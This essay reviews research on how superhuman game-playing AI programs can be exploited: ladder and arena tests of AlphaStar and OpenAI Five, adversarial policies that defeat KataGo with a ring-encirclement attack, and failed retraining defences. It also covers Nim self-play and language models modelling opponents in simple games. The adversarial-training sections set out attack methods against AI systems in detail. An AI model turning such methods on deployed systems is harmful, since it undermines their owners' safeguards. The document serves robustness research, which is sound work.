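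In 2019, the final version of AlphaStar played on Battle.net, StarCraft II's official online service, against people who had agreed to take part. It had to view the map through the game's camera, as human players do, and DeepMind limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds. It was rated above 99.8% of ranked players on the European server with each of the three races. A version trained only to imitate human players was rated above 84% of them.

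The ladder test measured AlphaStar's strength while giving opponents little chance to learn how it played. AlphaStar played anonymously, and DeepMind cut an earlier round of testing short when the anonymity broke down after 50 games. For the final round, DeepMind spread the games over several accounts. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

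The final version of AlphaStar played only 30 games with each race. Suppose one opponent in a hundred used a strategy that always beat it. The chance of not meeting that strategy in 30 games would be 0.99<sup>30</sup>, or about 74%. If the strategy did turn up, the game would look like an ordinary loss. Raza "RazerBlader" Sekha, a StarCraft professional, noticed one game in which AlphaStar lost to an odd all-air army, but one game isn't enough to tell whether the same army would have won again.

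The ladder result doesn't show how AlphaStar would have done on an unfamiliar map. The game's publisher changed the set of maps a few weeks before the test, and rather than retrain AlphaStar for the new ones, DeepMind had it play only on the four that remained from the old set. The rules allowed this, since human players may also limit themselves to four of the seven maps.

### OpenAI Five and its Arena

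OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for five-a-side Dota, learned without imitating human games. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it played 80% of its practice games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. The team also varied the heroes and the items they bought so that the program would meet a wide range of situations.

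The training system processed about a million steps of play per second. Each step covered 0.133 seconds of game time, so the system played roughly a day and a half of Dota every second. At that rate, 180 days of training would contain about 66,000 years of play. The true total was probably lower, because the rate varied and both sides of a game may count separately, but it was still in the tens of thousands of years.

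On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. The teams could use only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hand-written rules determined some of the program's choices, such as which items to buy. OpenAI Five reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, slightly faster than the typical human time of about 250. It also received all the visible information at once, while a person has to click around the map to see it. A program can win fights through such advantages without having a better strategy, which makes its victories hard to interpret. The advantages matter less when interpreting its defeats, since a team that wins despite them has probably found a weakness in its play.

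Berner and colleagues didn't regard the OG match as proof that the program could handle everything people might try, so OpenAI opened it to the public from 18 to 21 April in an event called the Arena, to see whether people could consistently exploit it with creative or out-of-distribution play. OpenAI said it had known that its one-against-one bot was exploitable but didn't know how exploitable the new one was. Irpan (2019), an AI researcher writing just after the match, argued that if enough ordinary teams tried, one would have to win eventually.

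GamesBeat reports that people needed 459 games to get their first win against OpenAI Five, which went to Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. In all, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games, and OpenAI Five won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%. In 3,140 of those wins, the human team abandoned the game, sometimes right after choosing heroes. Excluding the abandoned games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99%.

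Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 human victories. One team won ten, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). The other 28 teams shared the remaining 32 wins, so at least 24 teams won only once.

ONE Esports reports that the ten wins came in a row and that the team consistently used split-pushing, a strategy in which heroes spread out along the different routes to the enemy base and destroy buildings there instead of gathering for one big fight. OpenAI Five relied heavily on big fights. Early in training, it fell far behind whenever opponents avoided them. Later versions played better when behind, but some of that weakness may have remained.

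Luck can't explain the ten wins in a row. Teams that won at least once won 24% of their games, according to GamesBeat, and a team with a 24% chance in each game would win ten in a row about once in 1.6 million attempts. The players had evidently found something that worked and that they could repeat, while OpenAI Five, which trained only on self-play, did not learn from its defeats.

François Chollet took the Arena as a sign that the program was brittle, since players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably within days. One team did so, and perhaps a few others, but most of the winners don't seem to have been able to repeat their success. *Our New DoTA-Playing Overlords* quotes OpenAI's view that nobody found the "easy-to-execute exploits" typical of hand-programmed bots. Both descriptions fit the numbers, because the program had a weakness, but using it took skill or persistence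 that nearly all the teams lacked.

The Arena also doesn't show that people in general adapt quickly. If each of the 3,193 teams had only a one in 1,000 chance of discovering a winning strategy, there would be about a 96% chance that at least one would succeed. Many teams were searching at once, and the news covered only the successes. Comparing a person's ability to adapt with a program's would require following the same players from their first game and counting their failures as well.

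A high win rate against people also doesn't show that a program is close to unbeatable. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its Arena games against people. Berner and colleagues then trained a second program, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game, using two months and about a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI Five had needed. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five, though it may have been better all round rather than a specialist in one trick.

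Changes to the game caused OpenAI more trouble than its human opponents did. Dota's publisher released several new versions during training, with new items and abilities and, in one case, a changed map. The team altered the network to fit and resumed training. Because it didn't have to start again, it could move to the latest version only eight days before the match with OG. Professional players also have to practise after an update, but they can read what has changed and start trying it out that day.

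### Two months at the top of a ladder

The agent for the online strategy game Generals.io is better evidence about repeated play, because its developers left one unchanged version on the public ladder from 8 April to 8 June 2026. Each player makes at most one move per half-second turn, so quick reactions matter less than in StarCraft. The agent had trained for seven days on four graphics processors. Its training settings imply about 40 billion turns of practice, or about 630 years at the speed people play.

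*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* reports that the agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped those two months. Its average lead over the next player rose from 6 points on the site's scale in the first five weeks to 15 in the last five. The lead should have shrunk if players had found a reliable counter-strategy. Part of the rise may have come from the strongest people playing less, since the site lowers the scores of inactive players.

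The agent's results against individual opponents show this more directly. It had a winning record against all 24 opponents who played it at least ten times. The table gives its record against its two most frequent opponents and the two who did best against it. Two of them also played later games against the same version, up to 20 September.

| Opponent | Agent's wins and losses, April to June | Share won by agent | Later games |
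|---|---|---|---|
| Mithraaaa | 184–65 | 74% | 5–2 |
| Kongbai | 112–18 | 86% | – |
| shimatetsu | 25–17 | 60% | 7–1 |
| KyIe VaIentine | 12–9 | 57% | – |

Mithraaaa, whom players regard as the best ever, played the agent 249 times in two months. That is far more practice against one fixed opponent than MaNa or the Dota teams had, but there is no sign in the scores that it helped. There is no sign of it in the 15 later games either, though they are few.

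These results count against the idea that people will always find a weakness in a frozen policy if they play it often enough. But the ladder players weren't organised to look for weaknesses. The site's matchmaker chose the agent's opponents, and the games counted towards their ratings, so players risked losing points if they experimented with absurd plans. The scores also don't show which plans people tried. All the games are public, so anyone could check whether the agent's regular opponents changed their approach and whether that helped.

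During a game, the agent tracks where it has seen enemy armies and how the opponent's territory has grown. It clears this memory when the game ends and carries nothing into the next one. It didn't need to adapt, at least against these opponents.

### What people learned from the programs

People learned from the programs even when they couldn't beat them. Fan Hui, the European Go champion, lost 5–0 to AlphaGo in October 2015 and said that it had made him a better player. By the following March, his world ranking had reportedly risen from 633rd to around 300th. In Dota, a semi-professional who tested OpenAI's bots surprised the much stronger player Arteezy with a strategy learned from the one-against-one bot, although Arteezy was winning the game and had seen the strategy once before. The tester had learned it without anything like the bot's months of training.

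The broadest evidence comes from professional Go. Shin, Kim and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023). They compared each move with the one a superhuman program would have chosen. After such programs appeared, human moves improved significantly. Players also tried new moves more often, and their new moves tended to be better than before.

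The method favours players who copy the programs, because it uses a program to judge play. Programs can also be wrong, as KataGo's defeat by an amateur shows. But if the improvement is real, the professionals learned differently from MaNa, who made his discovery in the middle of a game. They could study with the programs for years, checking any position as often as they liked. People, too, may need a lot of practice to change how they play at the highest level.

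## Searching for strategies that beat superhuman Go programs

Public play is a haphazard way to find a program's weaknesses. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of none who had exploited the weakness that the team's program found in 2022.

Wang and colleagues trained an adversarial policy, a player that learns only to beat one particular system and may play badly against everyone else.

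### Training an opponent for KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. In self-play, a program learns from both sides of its games, but they trained the adversary only on its own moves because they wanted it to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. The adversary had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could feed any position into KataGo's network and observe the output.

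When looking ahead, the adversary searched its own moves much as KataGo does, but it used this access to get the replies from KataGo's policy network. Its search can therefore rate a plan highly even if the correct reply would defeat it, provided KataGo's network seldom chooses that reply.

The adversary began with random weights and would have learned very little by playing only strong opponents, so it first played a weak early version of KataGo. Whenever it was winning often enough, it moved on to a later version, and then to versions that searched further before each move.

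The first strategy the adversary found exploited the scoring rules. A Go game ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo used, stones count as alive unless they have been captured. The adversary took one corner and scattered a few doomed stones over the rest of the board. KataGo, playing without search, passed without capturing them. The adversary then passed too and won on points. KataGo lost this way in 247 of 250 games, although its network gave it a better than 99.5% chance of winning after its last move.

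Finding this trick took only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, but it no longer worked once KataGo examined 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues also blocked it with a hand-written rule that stops KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The adversary then lost all 1,600 test games. They repeated the whole attack against the patched program and found a much more serious weakness.

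### The cyclic attack

Connected stones stay on the board as long as they touch at least one empty point, which Go players call a liberty. The new adversary starts by placing a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds this group with a ring of connected stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring, filling its liberties. KataGo could still save the ring, usually by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late.

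In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% before move 10. The adversary started the inner group at move 20, began the encirclement at move 74, and did not close the last way out until move 189. The team's Go expert thought that someone who had played for a few months might have found a saving move. In games like this, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

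The adversary examined 600 positions per move throughout. The table gives its results against KataGo without the passing rule.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer, so although search helps, it doesn't help enough to be a practical defence. They also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions it could still have won, and it chose a losing move in all five.

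Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day. Wang and colleagues estimated that this was about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) recalculated KataGo's total in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and got 10%.

### Why this isn't just stronger play

Games against people show that the adversary, which took less compute to train than KataGo, is not the better Go player overall. A novice on the team beat it as both black and white. It then played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, where it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The adversary's wins therefore suggest a blind spot in KataGo.

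Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. If the adversary had beaten KataGo through general skill, it should have beaten the amateurs easily too. It was at a disadvantage against them because its search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than a person's, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have helped much.

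An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that the ring itself causes KataGo's misjudgement. They took a position from a real game and broke the ring by changing the colour of one stone. This moved the score by at most a point and did not change which groups were safe, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards completely differently.

Other programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both at settings that should be superhuman. These win rates are low, but a beginner would expect to win none of these games.

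Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, did far better after studying the adversary's games. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a top KataGo bot without computer help, and also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each examined 100,000 positions per move. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs.

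A plan that weak players could stop therefore won repeatedly, as one would expect if training on data produces only narrow skill. But the 2022 version of KataGo had never trained against such a plan. How KataGo played after training against it is more informative, because a learner that understands why the plan works should be able to stop variations of it.

### Three defences

Tseng and colleagues examined three ways to defend a Go program against the attack. Two retrain KataGo, and the third replaces its type of network. The table lists the attacks that succeeded, with the defender's visits per move in brackets. The last column compares the total computing power used to train the attacker, including the earlier adversaries it was developed from, with the total for the defender.

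| Defence | Attack | Win rate | Win rate against more search | Attacker's share of defender's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 91% (512) | – | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65% (4,096) | 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% (4,096) | 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Last adversary of the series | 59% (4,096) | 42% (65,536) | 26% |
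| Nine rounds | New adversary, many stones in danger | 81% (512) | 4% (4,096) | 5% |
| Nine rounds | New adversary, opens by passing | 91% (512) | 5% (4,096) | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained original adversary | – | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

#### Hand-made positions

KataGo's creator, David Wu, began the first defence in December 2022. He spent hours preparing positions in which the attack was under way, along with contrasting examples, and started about one in 1,250 self-play games from them. "We'll see if that tiny rate has any effect on learning them", he wrote.

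By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 400 games against a new KataGo network that used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of its games against that network at 4,096 visits. At 100,000 visits, it won 7 of 40 games. It still captured rings of stones, but now built them along the side of the board instead of in the corner.

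Wu kept adding positions to KataGo's training, including some that online players had found. Tseng and colleagues attacked the network of December 2023, which had received more than three times as much of this training. One of their adversaries again used a ring. Another created a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, expecting to capture one back. The rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, and a group of the adversary's stones that had looked dead survives. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids.

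In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to the training data. By May the win rate of the ring attack had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older adversary for another 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train the May network. It learned to build a larger, longer ring and won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits.

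The newest network they attacked is from May 2024. KataGo's developers started releasing networks with a larger, stronger design that same month, and these results don't show how well those networks resist attack.

#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu fixed weaknesses as people reported them, using a tiny share of the training games. Tseng and colleagues made the process systematic. They trained KataGo against the latest adversary until its results stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. In KataGo's training stages, 18% of its games were against the adversary and the rest were ordinary self-play, to preserve its skill at normal Go.

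In every round, KataGo soon beat the adversary it was training against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it kept beating the earlier ones too. The nine rounds of defence took 282 GPU-days, while the attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The training made KataGo slightly weaker. The undefended version won 66% of its games against the final one at 4,096 visits.

But the adversary from the ninth round, which KataGo had not yet trained against, won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its main innovation was a small diamond of stones inside the ring. To a person, the nine adversaries' rings look only slightly different and are about equally easy to counter.

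The defence looks better against opponents that had no part in the series. Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary that leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture while KataGo forms an elongated ring. The adversary eventually threatens to cut the ring in two, and KataGo fills its own last liberty to keep the ring connected. This adversary won 81% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, where KataGo is superhuman, but only 4% at 4,096, and further training brought little improvement. Another new adversary's win rate fell from 91% to 5% over the same range. By contrast, the original adversary had quickly progressed from beating the undefended KataGo of 2022 at low search to beating it at high search.

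The nine rounds clearly made KataGo harder to attack, but they may not have made it safe even from attacks that use little compute, because an adversary's progress in training is hard to predict. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked. The ninth adversary's success at 65,536 visits also shows that a weakness remained.

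#### A different kind of network

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points and passes it across the board layer by layer. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group is alive, which might fail on larger groups. A vision transformer might avoid this problem because every layer can directly relate distant parts of the board.

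Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer-based Go program from scratch by self-play, using 563 GPU-days. They estimate that it reaches the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits and slightly exceeds that level at 65,536. The original adversary, which had not trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After another 409 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. The adversary's training used more than four times as much compute as the transformer's in total, but most of that went into learning to beat KataGo. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at 65,536 visits and found it the easiest of the defended programs to attack.

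The transformer misjudges rings even on a small 11 by 11 board. In one position that Black is winning, it gave White an average winning chance of 79.9% at 512 visits. When Tseng and colleagues swapped one stone to break the ring, the figure fell to 1.7%. Increasing the search to 2,048 visits corrected the error in the original position.

The transformer also had a more ordinary weakness, a notoriously difficult opening sequence called the Flying Dagger. The transformer won two of its three games against professionals but lost one to Ryan Li, who played this sequence. Early versions of KataGo played it badly too, until its developers added positions from the sequence to the training by hand. The transformer's training didn't include those positions. In a second game, Li agreed to avoid the sequence, and the transformer won.

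### Where the blind spot comes from

The transformer experiment makes it unlikely that convolution is the cause, though Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper transformer, or something else entirely, might solve the problem. They also mention another team's hybrid of the two network types, which resisted ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable.

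They think self-play is a more likely cause. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and judgment may have no reason to build strange rings, so its training never corrects how it misjudges them. More self-play doesn't seem to fix this. As the transformer trained, it became stronger at Go but also more vulnerable to the original adversary, and so did a convolutional network trained alongside it for comparison.

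Lack of variety may not be the whole explanation, though, because KataGo faced ring attacks over nine rounds of training and still misjudged the next one. The variety in those rounds was arguably narrow, since each adversary was developed from the one before and all of them used rings. AlphaStar's league trained against a much wider range of opponents. Nobody in these experiments trained KataGo in a league, so it is unknown how that would affect the ring attack.

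A third possibility is that KataGo lacks the general concept that a group dies when it runs out of liberties, whatever its shape. People learn this concept and can count the liberties of a ring as they would those of any other group. Tseng and colleagues think that an amateur can defend against their ring attacks virtually every time by capturing the stones inside first, and that this is easy to explain to a novice. Someone who knows how to beat one of these attacks almost certainly knows how to beat them all.

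KataGo, by contrast, learned to handle the rings it had seen in training, but this carried over poorly to rings of another size or with other stones inside. In the published version of the work, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) write that existing methods of training Go programs don't let them generalise from a limited number of attacks. They suggest either finding more efficient ways to generate very many attacks or making the program learn more from each one, which, unlike the first approach, would resemble what the novice does.

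The missing concept and the lack of variety may well be the same problem. A program is unlikely to learn a general rule about liberties if a rough shortcut works in almost every game it plays. But a network could also see the relevant positions constantly and still not learn the rule behind them. This possibility is easier to study in a game whose rule mathematicians already know.

### A simple rule that self-play doesn't find

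Nim is such a game. Players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player can find the best move by writing the heap sizes in binary, one above the other, and counting the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move will lose against correct play. Otherwise, that player can win by making the number of ones in every column even.

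Take heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Only the twos column is odd. Taking two counters from the heap of 3 leaves 1, 4 and 5, which makes all the columns even. The opponent must then make at least one column odd, and the winner keeps making them all even again until no counters are left.

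Neural networks often have trouble learning parity, which is whether a number is odd or even. If a corner of a Go board is covered, the rest still gives a fair idea of who is ahead. In Nim, hiding a single heap can make it impossible to tell who is winning, and removing one counter can turn a won position into a lost one. A network learning Nim therefore has few partly correct patterns to build on.

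In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) built an AlphaZero-style self-play program. AlphaZero is the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess. They trained their program on Nim boards of five, six and seven heaps, where the heaps start with 1, 3, 5 counters and so on. Since the rule gives the right answer for any position, they could check the program's networks directly instead of relying on its results against other players.

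| Heaps | Possible positions | Simulations per move | Value network's accuracy | Policy network's choice of move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | about 90% | much better than random |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | above 60% | less of an advantage |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50% | almost random |

The accuracy figures make the program look better than it is. By the parity rule, the player to move is winning in 3,456 of the 3,840 positions on the five-heap board, so a network that always predicted a win would also be right 90% of the time. The policy network's results are easier to interpret and show the same decline. By seven heaps, the network hardly helped in choosing a move.

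On the seven-heap board, the program's rating against its own earlier versions rose for about 420 rounds of training and then stalled. The program got better at beating them without learning how to evaluate the game, so the rating alone would have misleadingly suggested steady progress for most of that time.

Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, who gets the best possible result from the starting position against any opponent, from an expert, who finds the best move in any position that can arise. A champion needs less knowledge because it can steer games into familiar positions. KataGo is not even a champion, because the ring attack beats it from an empty board.

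In chess, search usually corrects this kind of error. Zhou and Riis gave Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, a chess position that works like a small game of Nim. Leela's policy network gave a losing move a probability of 50.4% and the winning move 20.7%, but search found the right move after examining three positions. In a real game against the program Stockfish, however, Leela missed a forced checkmate in five moves even after examining more than a million positions. A conventional chess program would find it almost at once.

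The Nim experiment used a small network that read the heaps one after another, and the program ran at most 100 simulations per move. Zhou and Riis found that adjusting the settings made little difference, but a much larger network or a different design might still succeed. It's also unclear whether people would do better without help. Anyone can apply the parity rule after a short explanation, but most people could probably play Nim for years without discovering it. The result shows that self-play can miss a simple rule, but not that people learn such rules from a few games.

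### Would people do any better?

Defenders of the programs can reasonably object that the test was unfair. The adversary could query KataGo's network without limit, and it trained against an unchanging copy of KataGo for the equivalent of six years on one graphics processor. No human player has ever faced anything like this. If a machine could train for years against a copy of a grandmaster, with the copy's memory wiped after every game, it would very likely find tricks that worked on the grandmaster too.

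That seems right about the existence of weaknesses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that KataGo had to have some, since perfect play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go. Finding a weakness in KataGo doesn't prove that people have none.

Unlimited access matters less once someone has found a winning strategy. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo lost games to an adversary that had never queried their networks. Pelrine had no special access to the KataGo bot either, and won with a strategy learned from game records. The adversary did need access to find the strategy, however.

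KataGo overlooks a danger that a novice can learn to see, whereas a grandmaster's hidden weakness might be a subtle misjudgement that only another expert could punish. Tseng and colleagues account for this kind of mistake in their standard for a robust program, which requires that an ordinarily skilled person, without hindsight, could never step in during a game and reliably do much better. None of the defended programs met this standard.

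The comparison only works if the imaginary grandmaster also forgets every game. A real grandmaster would remember losing a ring of stones and watch for it next time, which a frozen policy can't do.

Tseng and colleagues suggest defending a program by updating it while its opponent is still learning how to beat it, but they didn't test this. The defence might work, since KataGo learned to beat a known adversary in the nine rounds with as little as eight GPU-days of training. But that is still a lot of training for a lesson that a person might learn from one lost game.

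## Detecting and exploiting an opponent's habits

KataGo loses to the same plan again and again partly because it keeps no record of earlier games. A language model can receive such a record as text, but to benefit from it, the model has to be good at opponent modelling, which means predicting an opponent's next move from past ones.

Repeated rock-paper-scissors tests this skill almost in isolation. Random play wins only a third of the rounds, so a player who wants to do better has to find a pattern in the opponent's choices.

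### Fifteen bots

In *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior*, Brockbank and Vul (2024) had students play against bots, simple programs that choose their moves by a rule. A game lasted 300 rounds, with three points for a win, none for a draw and minus one for a loss. The data cover 411 people and 129,087 choices.

Caroline Wang and colleagues then had four language models play the same 15 bots: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT 5.1, and GPT OSS 120B, a smaller OpenAI model that anyone can download. Each model played 20 games against every bot, making 90,000 choices.

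Seven of the bots follow a fixed rule 90% of the time and otherwise pick one of the other two moves. The simplest rules depend on a single earlier move. One bot usually plays whatever beats its own last move, so it tends to go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. An alert player can spot this quickly, since five such steps in a row are about 140 times as likely from this bot as from a random player.

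The other eight bots adapt. Each counts one kind of pattern in its opponent's play, predicts the next move from the counts and plays to beat that move.

### Working out one bot's rule

One of the harder fixed bots repeats its move after a win. After a loss it switches to the move that beats its last one, and after a draw to the move that its last one beats. The table shows the bot's next move in each case after it has played rock.

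| Last round | Bot's usual next move | Winning reply |
|---|---|---|
| Bot's rock beat scissors | Rock | Paper |
| Bot's rock lost to paper | Paper | Scissors |
| Both played rock | Scissors | Rock |

A player who starts by choosing at random can find the bot's pattern only by sorting rounds by the result of the previous round. Counting how often the bot plays each move reveals nothing, because all three come up equally often. Counting how often it repeats or switches doesn't help either, because wins, losses and draws are equally common and their effects cancel out. After 30 rounds, the player will have seen about ten rounds following each result, and the bot will have followed its rule in about nine of every ten.

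A player can exploit the bot after learning only part of its rule. Someone who knew only what the bot does after losing, and guessed the rest of the time, would win about 77% of rounds, because each win leads to another round they can predict. That compares with about 48% for someone who knew only what it does after a draw. People mostly learned the less useful part, winning reliably after draws but not after the bot had won or lost. Their overall win rate against this bot was 41%.

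### How people and models did

The table shows people's average win rates against the seven fixed bots and how the models compare. Guessing wins 33% of rounds, and a player who knew the bot's rule would win 90%.

| What the bot's move depends on | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT 5.1 | GPT OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One earlier move (four bots) | 59–67% | Higher than people | Well above chance |
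| Who won the last round (two bots) | 40–41% | Clearly higher than people | Near chance |
| Who won, and the bot's previous switch (one bot) | 34% | Near chance | Near chance |

The three stronger models also learned faster than people. Wang and colleagues report that these models settled near their best win rates much sooner, although people eventually reached similar rates, presumably against the bots they learned to beat. People took until the last 100 rounds to rise above chance against the two bots in the middle row.

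Nobody could exploit the last bot. Its rule sets a preferred switch for each of nine situations, so there are 3<sup>9</sup>, or 19,683, possible rules of that form. But each situation should come up about 33 times in 300 rounds, which is plenty for a player who keeps a separate count for each. The players had enough evidence but didn't organise it in the right way.

GPT OSS 120B got worse as its games went on. Wang and colleagues suspect that it couldn't interpret a long record of its opponent's moves. If so, giving a model such a record can make it play worse.

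All the players did worse against the adaptive bots. Against the two toughest, people and GPT OSS 120B won less than the one-third expected from random play, while the other models won slightly more. People did well against simpler adaptive bots. Of the 26 who faced a bot that tracked how their moves related to its own last move, 22 came out ahead. Against the bot with the most complex tracking, only 4 of 26 at least broke even.

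Language models have become much better at detecting and exploiting an opponent's habits. In an earlier experiment with games of only ten rounds, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than chance, and GPT-4 was still worse than people.

### What the fitted programs suggest

To find out why the models won more, Wang and colleagues looked for short programs that could predict each player's next move. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly edit programs and keeps those that score well. Programs scored higher the simpler they were and the more accurately they predicted the recorded moves. For each kind of player, the team chose the simplest program whose predictions were almost as good as the best one's.

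All the chosen programs keep a value for each of their own moves, based on the points it has earned, and count the opponent's moves to predict the next one. They differ mainly in what they count. The programs fitted to people and to GPT OSS 120B keep only three counts, for how often the opponent has played rock, paper and scissors. Those fitted to the Gemini models count what the opponent plays after each of its own moves, which takes nine counts, and the one fitted to GPT 5.1 looks back two moves, which takes 27. Wang and colleagues conclude that the stronger models probably win more because they keep more detailed models of their opponents.

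That can't be the whole explanation, because the stronger models also do better than people against bots whose next move depends on who won the last round. Counts of what usually follows such a bot's own moves help very little in predicting its next one, even if they go back two moves. Another difference between the programs may matter as much. After each round, the models' programs also update the values of the moves they didn't choose, using what those moves would have earned. The human program updates only the value of the move it played, so it learns less from every round.

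Wang and colleagues stress that the programs are hypotheses about behaviour. The programs also leave much of that behaviour unexplained. The one for Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the model's actual move a probability of about 49%, compared with 33% for a random guess. The human program describes average behaviour, and a skilled player might track far more.

### Was the comparison fair?

The models had a large advantage in memory. Before every move, each model received a full transcript of the game so far and an instruction to consider the opponent's strategy. People saw the result of the latest round and a running score, and had to remember the rest. They also hurried, taking an average of 691 seconds over 300 rounds, or about 2.3 seconds per round. With written notes and more motivation, they might have found the harder rules too.

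People knew that the bots' strategies were fixed, but the models' instructions didn't mention it. This gave people one advantage, because they could trust a pattern once it appeared without worrying that it was a trap.

These differences make it hard to say whether people or models recognise patterns better. They matter less to whether models can adapt at all, because finding an opponent's habit with the help of a transcript still counts as finding it.

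The bigger limitation is that the game is so simple. It has three moves, and each bot's rule depends on at most a few recent events. None of the fixed bots switches strategy when it starts losing, and the adaptive ones never change the kind of pattern they detect. A person, by contrast, can invent a plan that nobody had thought of, as MaNa did with his transport ship.

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) show that whether models or people do better can depend on the bot they play. They tested six older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, against two bots. The first bot repeats its move after a win and switches to the move that just beat it after a loss. Against this bot, the models won an average of 4.5 more rounds than they lost, while people won two more than they lost. The second bot switches to the move it just beat after a win and repeats its move after a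 loss. People won 6.4 more rounds than they lost against it, while the models lost 6.4 more than they won.

The second bot should be easy to beat because it repeats its losing move, so anyone who wins once can keep winning with the same move. People often repeat a winning move anyway, so some may have beaten the bot without noticing its pattern. Brockbank and Vul deliberately left out bots that a player could beat by repeating one move, which makes their results better evidence of adaptation.

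### Opponents that change

An adaptable player also has to notice when its strategy stops working. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, tested this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose to cooperate or defect in each round. Each player gets three points if both cooperate and one if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets five points and the other gets none. Partway through the game, the opponent switched strategies, for example from cooperating to defecting.

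The ten human participants needed 5.4 rounds on average to recover after their opponent switched strategy, while the best language model needed 3.7. This is weak evidence that models adapt faster, because the sample is small and there is no list of which switches the people faced. "Recovery" is also an odd measure of success, because it depends partly on whether cooperation returns to its earlier level, even though a player should stop cooperating with an opponent who now always defects.

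The paper's abstract also describes the models as rivalling or surpassing human adaptability, but its introduction lists as a finding that they adapt worse than humans. Some of the scores look impossible too. Against opponents that never switched, the model reportedly cooperated in 81.4% of rounds and averaged 4.25 points. Under the stated rules, a player who cooperates that often can average at most about 3.4 points, even if the opponent always cooperates. At least one of the two reported figures must be wrong, unless they cover different rounds.

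Adapting is even harder when every player is changing at once. An agent that tries a new strategy may not be able to tell whether its results changed because of the strategy or because its opponents got better or worse. *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for language-model agents that keep written advice on how to play and revise it as they go. Their system saves earlier versions of the opponents, then tests the old and new advice against the same saved versions with the same random events. It accepts the new advice only if that advice does better by a set margin.

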